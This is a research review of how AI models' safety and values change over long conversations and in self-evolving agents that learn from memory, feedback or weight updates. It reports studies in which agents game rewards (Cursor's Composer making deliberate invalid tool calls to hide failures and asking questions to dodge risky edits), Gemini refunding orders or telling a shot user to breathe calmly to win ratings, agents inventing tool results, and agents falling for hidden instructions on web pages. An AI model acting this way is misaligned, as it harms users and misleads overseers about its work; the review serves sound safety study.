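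In a separate test of one-sided persuasion, a model's stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds, but its behavior kept changing as the conversation grew to ten rounds. A developer who checked only stated beliefs could miss the later changes in behavior.

A model may have good reasons to change its answer, so these percentages don't measure a loss of values. GPT-5's stated beliefs changed most often, 72.7% of the time, when the other model gave it relevant facts. The safety questions were requests that one model would answer and another would refuse, and Geng and colleagues note that Claude's refusals often persuaded its partner that a request was harmful. Some of GPT-5's changes may therefore have been towards greater caution.

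The reading results are harder to defend as learning from good reasons. Models moved towards the politics of whatever they read. Longer extracts from conservative books generally produced larger shifts, while with progressive books the shift came early or not at all. Masking the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently shrink the shift, so the general slant of the text seems to have mattered more than particular facts. Someone who asks an agent to read a political book probably doesn't expect the agent's later choices to lean the same way as the book.

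### What happens to skill over the same length

If long contexts weakened values in particular, skills would hold up better than values. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) measured both by giving agents simple multi-step tasks, some harmless and some harmful, and inserting as many as 200,000 tokens of random text after the instructions.

| Model | Success on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
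|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | About 80% → 40% | About 5% → 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell to zero | Fell from about 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell by 10 points | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit |
| GPT-5 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further | Stayed very high |

The paper's abstract gives Grok's final refusal rate as about 10%, while its main text describes a fall by half, to about 40%. Either way, Grok fits the pattern of general damage, because it refused less but could no longer complete even harmless tasks. Refusing less often therefore didn't make it more effective at harmful tasks.

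Counting refusals has the opposite problem with GPT-4.1-nano, which refused harmful tasks more often as its skill halved. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of these refusals. Random text is also a poor stand-in for a conversation. Coherent text impaired GPT-4.1-nano less, and both it and Grok did better when the extra text came before the task.

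Much shorter conversations also reduce models' skill. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that average performance fell from 90% to 65% when users revealed a task's details over several turns instead of all at once. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations. Models that made a wrong assumption early tended not to recover.

*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested models in eight-turn conversations and found that, depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of tasks lost some behavior that had been correct earlier. Later turns rarely restored it. Medical answers also got worse in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used questions from real patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on its first answer to 59.0 on its second. Every model in the comparison declined, though follow-up questions may simply be harder.

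These declines aren't inevitable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before they answer, and found that at least one kept nearly all its performance when a question was spread over several turns. For some search methods, combining the details into one question eliminated the loss.

A model's skill therefore doesn't reliably improve over a long conversation as its values decay. The model may learn useful details of the task but still get worse at combining instructions or preserving earlier work. As in test-time reinforcement learning, continued use alone didn't reliably correct the mistakes.

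### OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) is the clearest statement from a developer that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might direct a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. OpenAI was describing a product that people were using, so the problem is not confined to simulated users.

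Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported over 95% reliability on a new set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them. It also found that the October version of GPT-5 stayed safer as conversations grew longer. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described further training that raised safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

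OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates for the 2026 gains. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of users at risk. The direction is still encouraging, because it shows that a long conversation doesn't have to make a model less safe. The May training taught the model to connect an ordinary-looking request with earlier signs of distress, so a longer conversation gave it more information about when to be careful. But as with other forms of adaptation, the improvement came from people who had identified the problem and trained the model to avoid it.

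### Lost values, lost coherence or a response to the user

Persona drift could mean that a model has lost its values, that it has lost track of the conversation, or that it is responding to what the user says. Each explanation implies a different remedy. If the model has lost its values, changing the subject should not restore them. If it has lost track of the conversation, it should recover when the clutter is removed or the instructions are restated. If it is responding to the user, it should recover when the user's messages change.

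Loss of coherence explains much of the decline in skill. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that mathematics performance in multi-turn conversations partly recovered when researchers removed the model's own earlier answers, which had often confused it. Loss of coherence also explains some safety failures. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training one model to remember them better also kept it aligned for longer.

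Movement along the Assistant Axis looks more like a response to the user. It depends on the subject and can reverse when the user returns to practical questions. The political shifts that Geng and colleagues measured also varied with the material the models had read.

Long conversations can expose a model that follows its values when a user wants help with a spreadsheet but not when a user is lonely or deluded. There is little evidence that the conversations destroy those values. The failure is better described as a flaw left over from training than as erosion, because the weights haven't changed and the same model might have failed just as badly if the same messages had come sooner.

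Users are also unlikely to correct this flaw. The simulated users who led Qwen and Llama to drift from the assistant character welcomed the replies that were bad for them, and the real people most at risk may be the least likely to object.

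## Learning from accumulated experience and feedback

An agent that keeps records of its work can learn from its own successes and failures instead of from examples chosen by a developer. Such agents therefore provide the closest test of whether feedback from use improves skill without correcting values. Shao and colleagues studied agents that changed their memories, weights, tools or workflows (the sequence of steps and models that handles a task). Where they measured both skill and safety, the agents generally got better at their work and became less safe. Some of the decline in safety came from feedback that rewarded the wrong thing, but some occurred even though the agent had learned from genuine successes.

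### What a coding agent learned from repairs

SE-Agent is a programming agent that keeps notes on its past attempts. Shao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model from Alibaba, and had it work on 50 real software faults for three rounds. They then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, such as spyware and ransomware, with and without the agent's notes in the prompt. With the notes, the model refused 87 requests (54.4%) instead of 159 (99.4%) and fulfilled 33 (20.6%) instead of one (0.6%). It neither refused nor fully complied with the other 40.

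The notes also made the model better at programming: it fixed 30 of 50 software faults instead of 23. This is the erosion pattern, and it appeared in a model that had refused almost every malicious request beforehand.

However, the two safety tests differed in more than the notes. Both prompts described the model as a helpful coding assistant, but the prompt with the notes also encouraged it to use lessons from earlier successes to complete the current task. That encouragement might weaken refusals by itself, and the study reports no test of it without the notes.

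Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ran a better control. Their agents, built on seven models, learned only from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, and retrieved three relevant records at each step. With these records, the attack success rate on harmful web tasks rose from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the team replaced the records with extra system instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%. So the content of the records caused the increase, not the added length.

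The team also read the cases in which the records had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most often, the agent had learned a routine from the records that was harmless in its original setting, such as how to light something, and followed it where it was dangerous. In other cases, the agent had only learned to format its commands correctly, so a harmful task that used to fail now succeeded. This raises the attack success rate, which makes a gain in skill look like a loss of safety. Formatting explained 38.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's new failures in the household tests, but only 9.1% in the web tests.

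Attack success rose early for all seven models and never returned to its starting level, even as the agents kept doing harmless tasks. We would expect this if ordinary tasks give an agent no reason to relearn when to refuse.

### Refunds and deep breaths

Bad feedback causes a different problem, deployment-time reward hacking, in which a system learns during use to do what has earned good feedback at the expense of what the user or operator wants. To test for it, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a memory of three successful and three failed interactions, followed by a new request.

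In the customer service example, an interaction counted as a success if the customer rated it at least 90 out of 100. According to the memory, refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explanations of company policy 2%. One past customer had asked about the return policy, received an unrequested refund and given a score of 99. When a new customer asked about the exchange policy, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded their latest order without answering the question, which lost the company money. The ratings measured satisfaction, and the model inferred from them that a refund was the best reply even to a question.

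In the medical example, reassurance and lifestyle advice had a 99% success rate, compared with 1% for sending people to the emergency room. The low scores came from people who had gone to hospital and learned that they had nothing serious, such as one whose chest pain was a panic attack. A user then wrote that they had been shot in the chest. Gemini told them to stay calm, rest and breathe steadily, and cited the success rates as justification.

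These ratings also leave out the worst outcomes. If 95 of 100 people with chest pain have nothing serious, an agent that reassures everyone will please those 95, and anyone who dies as a result can't give a rating. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't correct the agent.

With the memory, seven leading models gave unsafe responses 71.8% of the time on average. Without it, none of them did. The rate varied widely between models. In the one run with a full breakdown, the AI judge marked 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 responses as unsafe, but only 14 of GPT-5's. Human judges disagreed with the AI judge on at most two cases per model.

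*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 11 newer models. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses for five of them, without and with the memory. Each percentage is based on about ten cases.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
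| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Qwen3-max | 50 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

With the memory, ten of the 11 models had average unsafe response rates between 62.5% and 80%. Those ten already gave unsafe responses in 40% to 80% of the sales cases without it, so memory explains only part of the sales results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses, which shows that a model can read a misleading record of success without following it.

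A response from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, suggests how. It told the person with the gunshot wound to call emergency services, and explained that the poor ratings for hospital visits seemed to come from people who hadn't needed to go. But the judge still marked six of the model's ten medical responses as unsafe.

The 40 cases are good evidence that models will follow a bad measure of success, but weak evidence that their values changed. Shao and colleagues wrote the memories so that the harmful action had nearly always succeeded. In the published examples, they also defined success for the model as a high satisfaction score. Gemini cited that score as its "primary directive" when it reassured the gunshot victim. A human clerk with the same instructions and records might also hand out refunds without any change in values.

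### One refund and a sudden collapse

In a more realistic version, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B, during which the agent built up its own memory. They asked it ten test questions after every ten rounds. The safety of its answers stayed about the same until round 60, when it collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings.

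If one event can do this, a monthly check could miss the change until many customers had dealt with the changed agent. But the result comes from one simulated agent and ten questions, so each changed answer moves the score by ten points. The feedback was also far from natural. In the rating instructions published with the simulation, a customer who wants a drone gives a high score only if the seller lies about what the drone can do. An honest answer earns at most 0.2 out of 1, so the ratings reward deception.

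Safety fell more gradually when training changed the models' weights. Absolute Zero trains a model on coding problems that it invents and solves itself, running the code to check its answers. Shao and colleagues measured safety every ten steps over 200 steps of this training and found that it fell steadily. Many small updates seem to have added up, whereas the service agent could apply a single retrieved memory to every customer.

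### Skill and safety in the same agents

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) stresses that success at a task is not evidence of safety. Shao and colleagues collected task and safety scores for several agents, taking the task scores for Absolute Zero and SEAgent from their developers. SEAgent, which is unrelated to SE-Agent, operates a computer by mouse and keyboard and trains on tasks that get harder as it improves. AFlow searches for a better workflow without changing the model.

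| Agent | What changed | Skill | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent | Memory | 46% → 60% of software faults fixed | 99.4% → 54.4% of malicious coding requests refused |
| Absolute Zero, 7B coding model | Weights | 54.0% → 72.6% on mathematics | 70.5% → 63.5% safe answers to harmful requests |
| Absolute Zero, 14B coding model | Weights | 54.8% → 78.6% on mathematics | 66.5% → 60.8% safe answers to harmful requests |
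| SEAgent | Weights | 13.0% → 40.5% of tasks in a code editor | 39.5% → 55.3% of risky tasks completed unsafely |
| AFlow | Workflow | 81.6% → 93.3% on programming exercises | 36.3% → 5.6% of malicious coding requests refused |

Safety appears to erode in every row, but the rows aren't equally good evidence of how well deliberate safety training survives. The Absolute Zero models started from versions of Qwen2.5 that had little or no safety training, so their results provide little evidence on that question. The smaller coding model, for example, refused only 31.3% of malicious coding requests at the start and 0.6% at the end. AgentGen, a similar method that trains a model on planning tasks it has generated, provides better evidence because it started from a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. That model also became less safe.

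Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the problems that Absolute Zero had generated. They also used its correct solutions for ordinary supervised training of the same 7B coding model. Safe answers then fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the original reinforcement learning. So the damage depended on the training method as well as the data. This fits the earlier finding that supervised training on mathematics weakens safety more than reinforcement learning does.

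Some of SEAgent's apparent loss of caution after training came from a gain in skill. In one test, a user asked it to type a question into a website that the browser marked as insecure. Before training, the agent avoided the danger only because it couldn't do the task: it clicked on the text box, waited and gave up. After training, it managed to use the insecure site. The loss of caution was real in another test, where a user wanted to frighten people on social media by inserting a horrific picture into a video. The untrained agent refused, but the trained one went ahead.

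AFlow's result may not reflect any change in the model's tendencies. Its best workflow had the model write three answers and then choose among them. Suppose the model refuses 36.3% of the time on each attempt, independently, and the workflow returns a refusal only when all three attempts are refusals. The refusal rate would be 0.363³, or about 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are probably not independent, so the match may be partly luck. Still, an operator who asks for several attempts and keeps the most complete one should expect fewer refusals even from an unchanged model.

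Nearly all these measures concern harmful requests. A small test of honesty found a change in the same direction. Shao and colleagues gave models 30 tasks that required a tool, but the tool was broken. With a memory of about 1,300 earlier plans, GPT-4.1 invented a result in 21 tasks, up from 18 without it, and Qwen3-Coder in 22, up from 19. Increases this small could easily be chance.

### Whether better feedback would fix it

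Better feedback should help the refund agent, because its ratings were wrong. It is less clear how better feedback would help SE-Agent, whose notes came from software repairs that had actually worked. A more accurate score for those repairs would still not have given the agent any information about malware.

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of feedback from that of memory. They gave models a mix of accurate and misleading memories on subjects such as health and finance, then asked three rounds of related questions, adding each answer to the memory. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious advice. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the risky behavior.

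| Model and condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no feedback | 49 | 67 | 59 |
| GPT-5, biased feedback | 49 | 73 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no feedback | 67 | 55 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, biased feedback | 66 | 72 | 80 |

By the third round, biased feedback had raised the rate by 19 percentage points for GPT-5 and 25 for Gemini. The questions and starting memories were the same, so the feedback caused the increase. But the memories were also harmful by themselves, since Gemini's first-round rate was only 27.3% with no memory.

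Xie and colleagues also gave the models tools for correcting their memories and searching the web. Gemini's rates then fell to 19%, 13% and 14%, and even with biased feedback they reached only 30% in the third round. So a model can use its skill to correct what it has learned, if it has the tools to do so and checks its memories against something other than past ratings. The study did not test fair feedback, so it does not show whether praise for careful advice makes a model safer as readily as praise for shortcuts makes it less safe.

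Experience can improve safety when it contains the right lessons. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file that sets their own character and rules. The team gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried to trick them with 30 web pages containing hidden instructions. Attack success fell from 53% to 33% for Qwen3-32B and from 23% to 13% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but by only one case in 30 for each of the other two. The likely reason for the improvement is that agents on the site often discussed security, as about a third of the 100 most popular posts concerned safety awareness.

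An agent can also learn from its own refusals. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the harmless ones and controlled what the agent remembered about them. Records of carrying out the harmful tasks made the agent steadily less safe. Records of refusing them prevented most of the decline, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data had a similar side effect.

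An agent's memory may lose good safety lessons that it started with. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that if an agent keeps the memories that improve its performance, it will gradually discard those that only prevent harm. For example, a note against emailing payroll files to outsiders never helps a bookkeeping agent finish a job, so it will look useless if notes are judged by the number of jobs finished. This can happen even if every job is scored accurately. To prevent it, an operator has to score avoided harm as well, or protect certain notes from deletion.

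### How far reminders help

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to trust its memory too much. Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and it still fixed 60% of the software faults. A similar instruction cut unsafe responses in the 40 reward-hacking cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. These instructions improved safety, apparently without reducing skill, but most of the unsafe behavior remained.

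Reminders had uneven effects on newer models. Liu and colleagues found that a reminder reduced Gemini 3 Pro's rate of unsafe responses from 90% to zero in sales, but only from 100% to 80% in medicine. GPT-5.2's rate stayed at 100% in customer service, and two other models gave more unsafe responses in sales.

Reminders worked best when a model already had the skill to spot the danger. In another test, agents looked for useful software online and found projects containing hidden malicious code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted 86% of these projects, but only 3% after a reminder to consider security. Gemini 3 Pro went from 95% to 3%. These models could evidently recognize the malicious code but hadn't been looking for it. ByteDance's Doubao model improved only from 88% to 83%, so it may have lacked the skill.

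Retraining can recover some of the safety that models lose through weight updates. One of the Absolute Zero models fell from 64.0% to 59.5% safe answers. Training it on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers raised this to 62.75%, recovering nearly three-quarters of the loss, but people had to supply the data for this purpose.

### Reward hacking in a live product

Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns from real users, so it is a useful check on all these simulations. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which it learned to exploit its reward.

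Composer calls tools to read files or run commands as it works on a task. Its developers originally threw out any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other case was harder to recognize, because users do want Composer to ask questions when a request is unclear. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and it learned to avoid risky ones by asking the user a question instead. Suppose a kept edit earns one point, a rejected edit loses one, and a question earns nothing. If the chance that the user keeps an edit is 40%, the edit is worth −0.2 points on average, so asking a question scores higher. Nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked, so without a change it would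 have made far fewer edits. The team noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to finish will complain. They treat each attempt to cheat as a bug report on the reward. Both of Composer's tricks do seem to exploit faults in the reward, which the developer could repair without giving up adaptation. But employees had to notice what the model was doing, decide that it was wrong and rewrite the rules, because users' reactions didn't make the repairs on their own. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that values need deliberate correction, but it also shows that a developer who watches closely can make the corrections quickly.

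Both tricks made Composer less useful, so Cursor had a commercial reason to look for them. A habit that pleased users at someone else's expense would have raised the score. Cursor's published results measure how often edits survived, how often users sent dissatisfied messages, and speed, but not refusals or honesty. At the time, Composer usually got its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. An hour is long enough for a user to find that the program no longer runs, but a security flaw exploited six months later would never affect the reward.
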